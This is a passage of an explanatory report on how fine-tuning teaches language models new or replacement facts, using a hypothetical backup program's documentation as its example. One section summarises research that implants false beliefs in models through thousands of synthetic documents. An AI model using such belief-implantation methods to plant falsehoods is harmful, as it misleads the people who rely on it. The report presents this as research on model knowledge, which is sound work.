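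In another run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Many old facts returned on their own as training continued, before a slow decline set in. The researchers suggest that the results differed because these answers were less predictable. A car's name makes it likely that the manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Product documentation is probably closer to the car example, since the kind of answer is also predictable from a question about a time limit. However, the new answers in the experiment never began with the same token as the old ones, and a company's documentation wouldn't be so cleanly separated. Removing the component also lowered recall of the new facts, so it isn't yet a usable repair.

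Facts taught in earlier fine-tuning can also partly survive after the model stops answering questions about them correctly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. When each fact was repeated in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact but still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than the original model did. In the median case, 69% of the increase from training remained.

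With 24 varied examples per fact, accuracy on the earlier facts was 46%. O'Neill and colleagues also varied the training of earlier and later facts separately. Accuracy on an early fact was 44–48% if the ten facts after it had varied examples and 8–9% if they had repeated ones, regardless of how the early fact itself was taught. If Tidemark fine-tunes the same model again for its next release and teaches one new setting by repeating a single sentence, the update could damage what the model learned from the 40 passages.

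### Attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues, who devised KnownPatch, attribute the errors to the model paying less attention to the name in the question. They measured this attention as the model produced the first token of its answer. As the share of new facts of one type rose, the attention gradually fell, and so did the model's accuracy on people it had already learned about.

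They then added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. This reduced errors both on the type of fact that was new and on real questions from Wikidata, so changes in attention seem to contribute. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though there were fewer errors, so lost attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

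Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against attention as the main cause. When they froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot just as much as when they trained every layer. The damage therefore doesn't depend on changing the attention weights, although attention can still shift because the feed-forward layers change its input.

The two accounts may be compatible, though neither group tested this. If less information about the name reaches the point where the model answers, a larger proportion of what remains comes from the question's wording, which many questions share. In the associative memory account, that would make the keys more alike, so they would interfere more.

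To find out which kind of resemblance matters, Dang and colleagues also trained the model on reasoning questions about new people, then tested it on variants of those questions about people whose facts it had already learned.

| Test question compared with the trained question | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
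| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Damage spread mainly through shared words, and shared meaning added little. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of spelling, because their town-like names, which they describe as semantically similar to real ones, also contain pieces of real names. Both sets of results are consistent with token overlap causing most of the damage.

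The two studies differ more on how many new facts it takes to cause damage. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests with invented places, the damage grew with the number of new facts. In Dang and colleagues' runs without familiar facts of the same type, a few new facts were enough. Their smallest test used new facts for 5% of the people, or about 50 questions, which is close to the size of Tidemark's documentation. Dang and colleagues also found the effect with real facts. They trained on 500 questions of each of four types. When every fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type was 37% lower than in a model trained only on known facts. For the other three types, it was about 3% lower.

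The number of weight updates also matters. Dang and colleagues ran a test of continued pre-training in which every birth year in the training data was new. With 16 text sequences per update, the model got 56% of the birth years of known people right. With one sequence per update, which meant 16 times as many updates, it got 2% right. Training only on known facts gave 66% and 42% in the same two settings, so the extra updates did some harm even without new facts. A team with only 40 examples may well train on them one at a time, but larger batches, without a higher learning rate, are probably safer.

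### Freezing layers and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one trains only the attention layers. The other, self-distillation, trains all the weights but penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of an earlier copy. The table shows the results for the 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
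|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (the better of two sizes) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | n/a | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones. It still learns the question-and-answer format, so the method would suit a company that wants to change its assistant's tone, but not Tidemark, which needs the model to learn new facts. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one of these parts, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the old ones. This suggests that the damage depends on how much the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained.

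Self-distillation is the more useful remedy here because the model learns the new facts too. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They froze a copy of it at that point, as the teacher, and continued training on the full set with this loss:

loss = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

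L_task is the usual loss on the training text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model being trained (the student) differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal. λ sets the weight of this term. The temperature τ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and values below 1 give more weight to the most likely tokens. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

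A model can learn a new answer even while a penalty keeps it close to its old predictions, as the sentence about Tidemark's deleted files shows. Suppose the teacher, like the base model, continues that sentence with "60" at a probability of 0.80 and "30" at 0.10. With λ and τ both at 1, the total loss for that token is lowest when each probability is halfway between the training target and the teacher's value. That puts "30" at (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55 and "60" at (0 + 0.80)/2 = 0.40. The new figure is now the most probable answer, and the old one is second.

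A model that samples its answers would therefore sometimes give one figure and sometimes the other. By the same calculation, τ = 0.5 would lower the probability of "60" only to about 37%. Kaplan and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show how close the second most likely answers were to the top ones, and they didn't look separately at new facts that replace a confident old answer. Self-distillation therefore looks well suited to protecting the answer about uploads, but less so to correcting the retention period.

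The other methods the researchers tried restrict the weights instead of the predictions. Penalties on the size of the weight changes left the held-out score at 80–83%, and LoRA did only slightly better. This may be because, as in the associative memory, the damage to an old fact depends on which keys a change overlaps with, and a limit on the size of the change doesn't take that overlap into account. In a test with 10,000 invented towns, comparing only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position protected old facts about as well as comparing the whole vocabulary. Comparing 76 random tokens didn't help, so the protection comes from preserving the ranking of the plausible answers.

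Marek and colleagues also nearly eliminated forgetting by applying a KL penalty to text the model had generated. Either method requires control over the loss function, so a team using a hosted service that only accepts examples would have to switch to an open model.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They measured forgetting with 229 held-out questions and response quality with AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare each response with a reference.

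| | Held-out facts correct at the end | Change from the peak | Change from the start | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | n/a | n/a | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Standard fine-tuning scored 86.9% after the third epoch, the best score that any of the three fine-tuned models reached after any epoch. Its score then dropped sharply, ending 7.4 points, or 17 questions, below that peak. The final score was 2.6 points, or six questions, below the starting score, a difference that could easily be chance.

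The figure measured from the peak helps decide when to stop training. For a company deciding whether to replace its current model, the relevant comparison is with the start, because its customers never used the model from the third epoch. The early rise probably came from learning how to answer such questions, since the base model had answered all 229 correctly when it saw examples in the prompt. Still, both remedies ended above the base model and standard fine-tuning ended below it, which agrees with the larger experiment.

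### Features of a single product

None of these experiments tested whether teaching a model one feature of a product damages its answers about another, but it is reasonable to infer that this can happen. Questions about Tidemark all contain its name and share words such as "files", "folder" and "backup", so their internal representations probably overlap a good deal, perhaps more than those of Bergadena and Milan. If so, the model's answer about interrupted uploads is at greater risk than its knowledge of European capitals.

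However, this finding may not apply to Tidemark, because Kaplan and colleagues asked one question about many places, whereas Tidemark's makers ask many questions about one program. The model has to use the rest of the question to tell the program's features apart, and it may do this well enough to keep them from interfering. The smallest set of invented places also had 1,000 facts, 25 times the number of passages Tidemark has.

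The company can check this by choosing held-out questions that vary in how closely they relate to the documentation. One group would cover Tidemark features that the 40 passages don't mention, another competing backup programs, and a third topics unrelated to software. All of them should be questions the base model answers reliably. If interference is the main cause of damage, the fine-tuned model's accuracy will fall most in the first group and least in the third. With an open model, the team could also compare its internal representations of the training questions and candidate test questions before training, and include the candidates that overlap most with the training questions.

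## FineTuneBench: teaching commercial models about fifty facts

A company with 40 passages is likely to upload a small file to a hosted service and leave most of the settings alone. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this approach by teaching five commercial models 50 to 150 facts at a time through OpenAI's and Google's services, then asking about the same facts in other ways. The OpenAI models learned to repeat most of the trained answers, and often all of them. On other questions that used the same facts, their scores ranged from 6% to 98%.

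### Four kinds of fact

The news items and fictional people were new to the models. The medical guidelines and function names replaced answers the models already had.

| Set | Example of a trained fact | How the test questions differ | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | It was 103 degrees at Dodger Stadium for the first pitch on 8 September 2024 | New wording, or a date in the future | 50 |
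| Fictional people | Zihipel weighs 189 pounds | New wording, a yes/no question, or a comparison of two people | 150 |
| Medical guidelines | Healthy adults should have the RSV vaccine from age 75 (previously 60) | A short case about a patient | 50 |
| Code | The function `chi2` is now called `chi_squared` | A request to write a line of code | 50 |

GPT-4o wrote the news questions from Associated Press stories of September 2024, which appeared after the models' training data ended. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-4o could already answer. The paper's text gives the number of remaining questions as 277, while its summary table lists 150. This difference doesn't affect the scores, because the experiments used a random 50.

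A program generated the 25 fictional people, giving each a random name and six facts, such as height, occupation and home city. The guideline changes were real, and Wu and colleagues kept only those the model didn't already follow. For the code set, they had another model invent new names for functions and classes in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. They kept only cases where the original model knew the real name, so every trained answer in that set contradicted something it already knew.

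The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training ran for up to 30 epochs on the new facts and up to 20 on the replacements. The batch size was 1, so 30 epochs on 50 pairs took 1,500 updates. GPT-4o then judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

### Trained questions and reworded ones

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
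|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Fictional people, trained questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Fictional people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Medical guidelines, trained questions | 96% | 60% | 72% |
| Medical guidelines, patient cases | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Code, trained questions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Code, coding questions | 18% | 6% | 6% |

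All three models memorised all 50 news answers, but when the questions were reworded, GPT-4o missed 22 and GPT-4o mini missed one. Without fine-tuning, rewording barely lowers GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about older facts. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), it scored 79.2% on the original questions and 78.3% on paraphrases. GPT-4o's errors on the reworded news questions therefore seem to come from how it learned those facts.

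Part of the drop on news may be due to the prompt format, which Wu and colleagues changed along with the question. In training, the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the question) required an answer of a few words, and the pair was labeled "Question" and "Answer". The reworded test used a different system prompt and no labels. Google Cloud warns its customers about this kind of mismatch. The news scores don't show how much of the drop came from the mismatch and how much from the rewording.

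Fine-tuning worked less well for the replacement facts than for the new ones. GPT-4o learned that the age threshold for the RSV vaccine is 75, but it recommended vaccination for a healthy woman of 72, giving the threshold as 60. Competition from the old answer may explain that error, but it can't explain them all. When asked for a line of code using the renamed `chi2`, GPT-4o wrote `chi2_stat`, which is neither the old name nor the new one.

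The OpenAI models memorised their training questions within 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on the altered questions kept improving up to 30. A team that stops as soon as the model can recite its training set may therefore stop too early. This conflicts with Gekhman and colleagues' advice to stop early, and *FineTuneBench* can't resolve the conflict because it doesn't test what the models forgot. The trade-off is also hard to track on OpenAI's service, which saves only the versions from the last three epochs of a job, so comparing epoch 10 with epoch 30 takes two jobs.

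Wu and colleagues also tried other ways of presenting the news facts to the OpenAI models. The best of these was blanking out the answer in a sentence and training the model to fill it in, which averaged only 40% on the original questions and 25% on the reworded ones. Plain question-answer pairs did better on both.

### The stadium temperature

The changed-date test changes only the date in a news question, moving it to a future year, so the model should decline to answer. GPT-4o mini declined 4% of the time, GPT-4o 6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%.

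In the printed example, GPT-4o learned that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. When the researchers changed only the year, it still answered 103. (The paper's text gives the new year as 2030 and its illustration gives 2025, but both were in the future at the time.) When they kept the correct date but reworded the question, it answered 93. The model had tied 103 to the wording of the original question and ignored the year.

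This is unsurprising given the training set. All the news came from one month, so training on the pairs did little to make the model attend to the year. The position of the figure in the answer may also have mattered. In training, "103 degrees" came immediately after the question, but in the reworded test GPT-4o wrote a full sentence, and the figure had to come after many of the model's own words. It had never been trained to produce the figure there.

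The 4% to 10% scores are weaker evidence than the example, because a model fails the test whether it repeats the trained answer or makes up another. The Gemini models also scored only 2%, even though they had memorised almost none of the news. There is also no score for the models before fine-tuning, although GPT-4o had answered "Unavailable" to the stadium question then. Counting how often the models gave the trained answer would have measured the problem more directly.

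Tidemark's makers could do that count with questions in which one detail makes the trained answer wrong, such as how long a competing program keeps deleted files, or how long Tidemark kept them three years ago. If the model answers "30 days" to both, it has learned to give that answer to questions about deleted files, largely regardless of the program or date. Adding some pairs about other programs to the training data might teach it to distinguish between programs, but Wu and colleagues didn't try anything similar.

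### Zihipel's weight

GPT-4o also learned that the fictional Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then gave the weight as 126 in the rewording test. Wu and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but the "reworded" question printed in the paper is identical to the trained one. If that is a misprint, the model could recall the fact only when asked in the original wording, as in the stadium example. If it isn't, something other than the wording changed the answer, such as the surrounding prompt or random sampling.

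GPT-4o may have given Zihipel another person's weight. In the paper's sample profile, another fictional person, Falekefud Rabajevu, weighs 126 pounds. If that profile was in the training set, interference between similar names could explain the mix-up, though the match could also be a coincidence. GPT-4o then denied that Zihipel weighs more than 150 pounds, which is consistent with 126 pounds but wrong, since Zihipel weighs 189.

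Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found numbers harder to teach than other facts. Their fine-tuned models nearly always got the order of magnitude right but often got the number itself wrong, such as 912 donors to a campaign instead of 578. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this. Product documentation is full of limits, prices and retention periods, and an answer of 45 days would sound as plausible to a Tidemark customer as the correct 30.

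### Using a fact to answer something else

The question about Zihipel and 150 pounds is one of a set of yes/no questions that each depend on one trained fact. The comparison questions, such as whether Zihipel is heavier than Tobameqem, each depend on two.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, before → after training | 38% → 45% | 63% → 54% | 57% → 61% |
| Comparison, before → after training | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |

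Half of these changes are gains and half are losses, and none is larger than nine points. GPT-4o mini is the most striking case. It answered 89% of the reworded direct questions correctly, so it could usually give a person's weight, but it did no better than chance at comparing that weight with a threshold. Whether a customer can recover a folder deleted six weeks ago is a question of this type, because the model has to recall the 30 days, convert six weeks to 42 days and compare the two.

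GPT-4o's printed answers are only "No" and "Yes", so it never wrote down the weight before judging it. Letting the model reason in writing might help, but Zhao and colleagues found that their models struggled to reason with fine-tuned facts even after training on worked examples. The same models had answered each of the reasoning questions correctly five times out of five when the facts were in the prompt.

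*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in combining memorized facts. The researchers taught small open models pairs of linked facts, such as which gene is active in the embryo and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the single facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required both, such as which drug targets the gene active in the embryo. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did little better than ones a fraction of their size.

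The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the name in the question from one layer into another while it was answering, which adds no information the model didn't already have. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose two- to sixfold. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it went from 12% to 50% on the biomedical facts. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model often stores a new fact in layers where the later steps of reasoning can't use it. The gain is an upper limit, since they used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers. They also developed a training method from this idea, which pulls the representation in a middle layer towards the one in a deeper layer. It nearly doubled two-step accuracy on the Qwen models, but it needs access to the model's internals, which hosted services don't give.

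### What limits the scores

The paper's headline averages are 37% on altered questions about new facts and 19% on those about replaced facts. Both averages include the two Gemini models, which learned almost nothing. The OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

Each figure is also the best score a model reached after any number of epochs. A model's scores on the trained and reworded questions may therefore come from different versions of it, and a company can deploy only one. There were 50 news questions, so each answer is worth two points, and GPT-4o's 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o on the reworded news questions could be chance. GPT-4o mini's lead over both is too large to be chance, and it also leads both on the 150 questions about fictional people.

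Wu and colleagues kept the services' default settings apart from the batch size and the number of epochs. They tried other batch sizes and learning rates on a small scale and saw no improvement. The defaults are a fair choice for testing what customers get, but they may explain the Gemini results. Neither Gemini model memorised more than 6% of the news or the people, and neither memorised any of the renamed functions. When asked about a fictional person, they mostly kept replying that no such person was known, even after 30 epochs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the service's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline such questions.

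Zhao and colleagues' results support that reading, because the team taught facts to the same two Gemini models. They trained nearly 700 versions, many on just 20 facts, and question-answer pairs gave the highest accuracy. But they used about 10,000 characters of varied training text for each fact, whereas *FineTuneBench* used one short pair. Two of the three researchers worked at Google and may have had more control over the training than a customer would. So Gemini 1.5 could learn new facts, but a customer with one pair per fact and the default settings shouldn't have counted on it.

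### Later tests

*Finetuning an OpenAI model*, a University of Cambridge course page, repeats the experiment more closely. It describes training GPT-4o mini in January 2025 on all 125 medical pairs for five epochs, which took about 15 minutes. Accuracy rose from 31% to 94% on the trained questions and from 36% to 66% on the patient cases. Some of those cases tested guidelines the model already followed. If it still answered correctly every case it had got right before training, it learned to answer about 47% of the others, not far from the 54% in *FineTuneBench*. One remaining error involved a woman taking the diabetes drug empagliflozin who was due for knee surgery in five days. The model told her to continue the drug until the day of surgery, but the correct advice was to stop three to four days beforehand.

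The original experiment gives no starting score for the patient cases. Given the starting score of 36%, some of its 54% probably comes from cases that GPT-4o mini would have got right without fine-tuning. The Cambridge researchers also trained without a system prompt and tested with one, and the model still answered 94% of the trained questions correctly, so changing the prompt doesn't always lower the score.

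OpenAI's service chose a learning-rate multiplier of 1.8 for their job and 1.0 for an example GPT-4.1 nano job in OpenAI's guide. If the defaults differ from model to model, some of GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4o may come from stronger training rather than from its size, which is the explanation Wu and colleagues propose.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap in open models. They invented 75 news items and tested whether models could work out what followed from them. For example, one item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the models had to give the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The larger Qwen 2.5 models did well when a news item was in the prompt but badly after plain fine-tuning on it. Training on questions and answers that the model had written about each item narrowed the gap.

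That gain almost vanished when Park and colleagues put the news item before the question in each training example. The model can then predict the answer from the news item, so the loss is small and the weights hardly change. OpenAI advises against training on answers that contain information missing from the prompt. If Tidemark's makers follow that advice by pasting the passage above each question, they may fail to teach the model the 30 days.

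Nobody appears to have published *FineTuneBench* results for a newer hosted model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that by November 2025 OpenAI was offering supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, and customers could fine-tune Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and all its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so the results for that model, a third of the OpenAI results, are now only of historical interest. The evidence that the gap persists comes mainly from open models, and results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o differed enough that the size of the gap can't be assumed for an untested model.

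## Training on facts that contradict what the model already holds

When GPT-4o got a replaced fact wrong in FineTuneBench, it sometimes gave the old value and sometimes a value that was neither old nor new. In a larger experiment that counted how often these outcomes occur, the most common result for facts the model had known beforehand was a knowledge conflict, in which the model gave both the old answer and the new one after training.

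### Two thousand altered facts

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) took 400 real facts of each of five kinds, including capitals, authors and the places where people studied, and replaced every answer with a wrong one. Germany's capital, for example, might become Paris. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered facts in two stages. In the first, the model memorised each pair of names with a meaningless token between them. In the second, it was trained on ordinary questions, which taught it what the token stood for.

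The researchers asked about each fact in ten new wordings, some plain and some ornate, and checked whether the output contained the true answer or the altered one. Before training, the model knew about 600 of the 2,000 true facts (30%).

| Answers given after training | Facts known before | Facts unknown before |
|---|---|---|
| New answer only | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Both answers | 37.2% | Not counted separately |
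| Old (true) answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

After training, the model gave the new answer at least once for 66% of the known facts and 56% of the unknown ones, so knowing the old answer didn't stop it from learning the replacement. But it still gave the old answer for 49% of the known facts, and the new answer fully replaced the old one for fewer than a third. The 7.1% of correct answers on unknown facts is odd, because training had offered only wrong answers to those questions. The model may have stored these facts too weakly to produce them before it had practised answering.

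The categories are rough. "Both" could mean that the model gave different answers to different wordings or two names in one long answer. "Neither" includes some grading errors, because several questions meant to get the name of a person's mother ask about parents, and an answer naming the father would be counted as "neither".

The two-stage method is also unusual, so ordinary fine-tuning might give different proportions. The 49% probably includes every fact for which any of the ten questions produced the old answer, so the rate per question could be much lower. If the questions were independent and each had a 7% chance of producing the old answer, it would appear at least once for about half the facts. Different wordings of one question aren't independent, so the real rate per question was probably higher than 7%.

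### Why the old answer survives in some wordings

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measure a conflict by the margin between the two answers:

margin = ln p(new answer | question) − ln p(old answer | question)

The new answer is more likely than the old one when the margin is above zero. In the earlier Tidemark example, the base model gave "30" a probability of 0.10 and "60" a probability of 0.80, so the margin starts at ln(0.10/0.80), or −2.08. Suppose training raises the margin by 4 on the trained question. On other questions, it rises by only a share of that amount, depending on how many of the same weights they use. The shares below are invented, and for simplicity every question starts from the same margin.

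| Question | Share of the push | Margin after training | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained question | 1.0 | 1.92 | 30 days, by about 7 to 1 |
| A close rewording | 0.6 | 0.32 | 30 days, by about 1.4 to 1 |
| Whether a folder deleted six weeks ago is recoverable | 0.4 | −0.48 | 60 days, by about 1.6 to 1 |

More epochs on the same sentence may not help much. Once the model gives "30" a probability of almost 1 in that sentence, the loss is close to zero and the gradient becomes small, even if "60" is still more likely in other wordings. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3-4B left the old answer with a high probability while the model learned the new one. They suggest that the two statements are so similar that strengthening one partly restores the other.

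Training on several wordings of a fact helps the model generalize to wordings it hasn't seen. When Wu, Das and colleagues taught the same small model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on unseen wordings was 52% after ten epochs on one wording and 91% after one epoch on ten wordings.

O'Neill and colleagues found something similar with invented facts that mostly contradicted general knowledge, such as a metal that melts when cooled. They graded each answer both leniently, accepting any answer that stated the fact, and strictly, requiring a correct answer to the question, such as whether a vessel made of this metal could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on one repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact without using it correctly. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Varied questions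 that asked only for the fact, with no worked applications, also removed most of the gap. For Tidemark, that would mean writing a couple of dozen varied examples about the retention period instead of one.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried directly lowering the probability of the old answer. Their method adds direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and a technique that makes the result less sensitive to later weight changes. It raised accuracy on reworded prompts by an average of 12 points over plain LoRA. But when they revised facts repeatedly, the model still forgot 27% of its unrelated knowledge.

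### Where the two answers compete

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested how models resolve conflicting facts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people, then wrote a second biography for 1,000 of them with a different university or employer. They trained four open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies as plain text, and trained separate copies without the contradictory biographies for comparison.

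When asked to complete a sentence about one of the 1,000 people, each model gave the second biography's answer in about half the cases. If two of Tidemark's 40 passages gave different retention periods, the model might well split its answers between them the same way.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answers diverge. This method converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted model and its conflict-free copy both put increasing probability on one answer until about layer 40. The conflict-free copy then put almost all its probability on that answer, while the conflicted model split its probability more evenly between that answer and the rival. The other three models also diverged from their conflict-free copies in the last few layers.

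The researchers could often change the model's answer by amplifying some of its attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that carry information separately. For each person, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the first biography's answer and multiplied those heads' output by five. This switched the model from the second answer to the first in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When they paired real facts from a public dataset with made-up alternatives, the method worked in 48% to 78% of cases, or 56% to 87% when they used only the heads that favored one answer and not the other.

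But the important attention heads differed from fact to fact. When the researchers intervened only on heads that recurred in at least half the conflicts, they switched 5% to 52% of the answers about fictional people and 3% to 29% of those about real facts. They found no general way to make a model prefer newer information, and their method requires knowing both answers in advance. They conclude that separate pathways probably carry the two answers, and that the prompt determines which is stronger. Their interventions covered only attention, so they don't show how the feed-forward layers store the competing facts.

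Prompt wording also affected which answer models gave in a test of another kind of conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, put a false capital in the prompt and tested whether 31 models would repeat it or give the capital they had memorised. Rewording the question, for instance as a sentence beginning "Of course", changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Because one of the answers was in the prompt, the size of the effect may be different when both are stored in the weights.

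### Forty thousand documents about one fact

A more forceful way to replace a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the new fact, and the target model trains on them as plain text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

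Models usually applied the false facts in tasks that went well beyond the trained wording. The researchers asked the cake model, for example, to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from common sense, only slightly reduced its use of the new fact. Models also kept to most of the facts through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In one test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

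Facts that contradicted basic knowledge held less firmly. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. False facts generally held better when the base model had assigned them a higher probability before training. A 30-day retention period is plausible for a backup program, so Tidemark's change should be among the easier ones to teach.

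The obstacle is the amount of text required. Models typically began to adopt a new fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while all of Tidemark's documentation might come to ten thousand tokens. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set for more epochs worked about as well. Varying the documents mattered mostly for indirect questions. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did well when asked about the fact directly, but much worse on tasks that merely depended on it. Slocum and colleagues also taught false facts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models using synthetic conversations, so the approach doesn't require an open model.

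Training this heavily on one fact has side effects. Models trained without the added web pages brought up the new fact in answers to distantly related questions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. When challenged, these models defended the fact better than models that had it only in the prompt. Their scores on general benchmarks held up, but they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral. A Tidemark assistant with the same weakness might more readily accept that the program has a tape menu, though the researchers didn't test such questions.

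### Two versions, both correctly described

The figures of 30 and 60 days contradict each other only if they describe the same version of Tidemark. If the period changed with version 5, a web page that gives 60 days for version 4 is still correct, and a customer who hasn't upgraded needs that answer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the sentence "Argentina are the world champions", which was true of the country's footballers from 2022 until the 2026 final and then became false.

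If two passages give different periods for version 5, the company has to find out which is right before training. If the passages describe different versions, both can stay, but the text has to make clear which version each one describes.

Suppose the new passage is only "Tidemark keeps deleted files for 30 days". The old web pages contain the same sentence with a different number, so the model can fit the new text only by moving probability from "60" to "30". If the passage begins "In Tidemark 5", the model can learn to link "30" to that version. It may still ignore the version if every example is about Tidemark 5, just as GPT-4o ignored the year in the question about the stadium temperature. The training set therefore also needs examples about version 4, with 60 days as the answer. The text should include release dates too, since customers may ask what applied last year without knowing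 the version number.

The version number should probably be in the same sentence as the figure. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that its contents were false, and the models learned the plausible facts almost as well as without the notice. They didn't test version labels, but a heading such as "Applies to version 4 and earlier" might have just as little effect.

Test questions need the same details, because otherwise the grader can't tell an outdated answer from a correct one about an older version.

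| Test question | Correct answer | Likely cause of the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long does Tidemark 5 keep deleted files? | 30 days | The old value survived |
| How long does Tidemark 4 keep deleted files? | 60 days | The new value overwrote a true one |
| I have Tidemark 5 and deleted a folder six weeks ago. Can I get it back? | No | The new value doesn't reach indirect questions |
| How long does Tidemark keep deleted files? | 30 days in the current version | The old value is still the default |

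The second question is especially important if the company uses DPO. Marking "60 days" as the rejected answer to a question that names no version could also make the model less likely to give that answer for version 4, where it is correct.

Asking each question several times in each of about ten wordings would show whether the model gives the old value, the new one, both or neither. A consistency score alone would miss the error if the model always gave the old value, such as "60 days". Practical requests are also worth including, because models in FineTuneBench that could recite the new names of renamed scikit-learn functions rarely used them in code.

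Putting the documentation in the prompt doesn't remove version conflicts either. In one test in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model was asked 100 questions and given a text containing the latest value for each. For 74 of them, the text also contained an older value, and the model answered only 11 of those correctly, compared with all 26 of the others. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because the model could answer 19 of the 26 without the text but none of the 74. Giving it a short selection of passages raised its score on the 74 questions from 11 to 19, and longer selections lowered it again, although both values were present every time. If Tidemark's makers switch to retrieval, they will still need to remove outdated passages or select passages by the customer's version.

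## Learning from technical manuals and news articles

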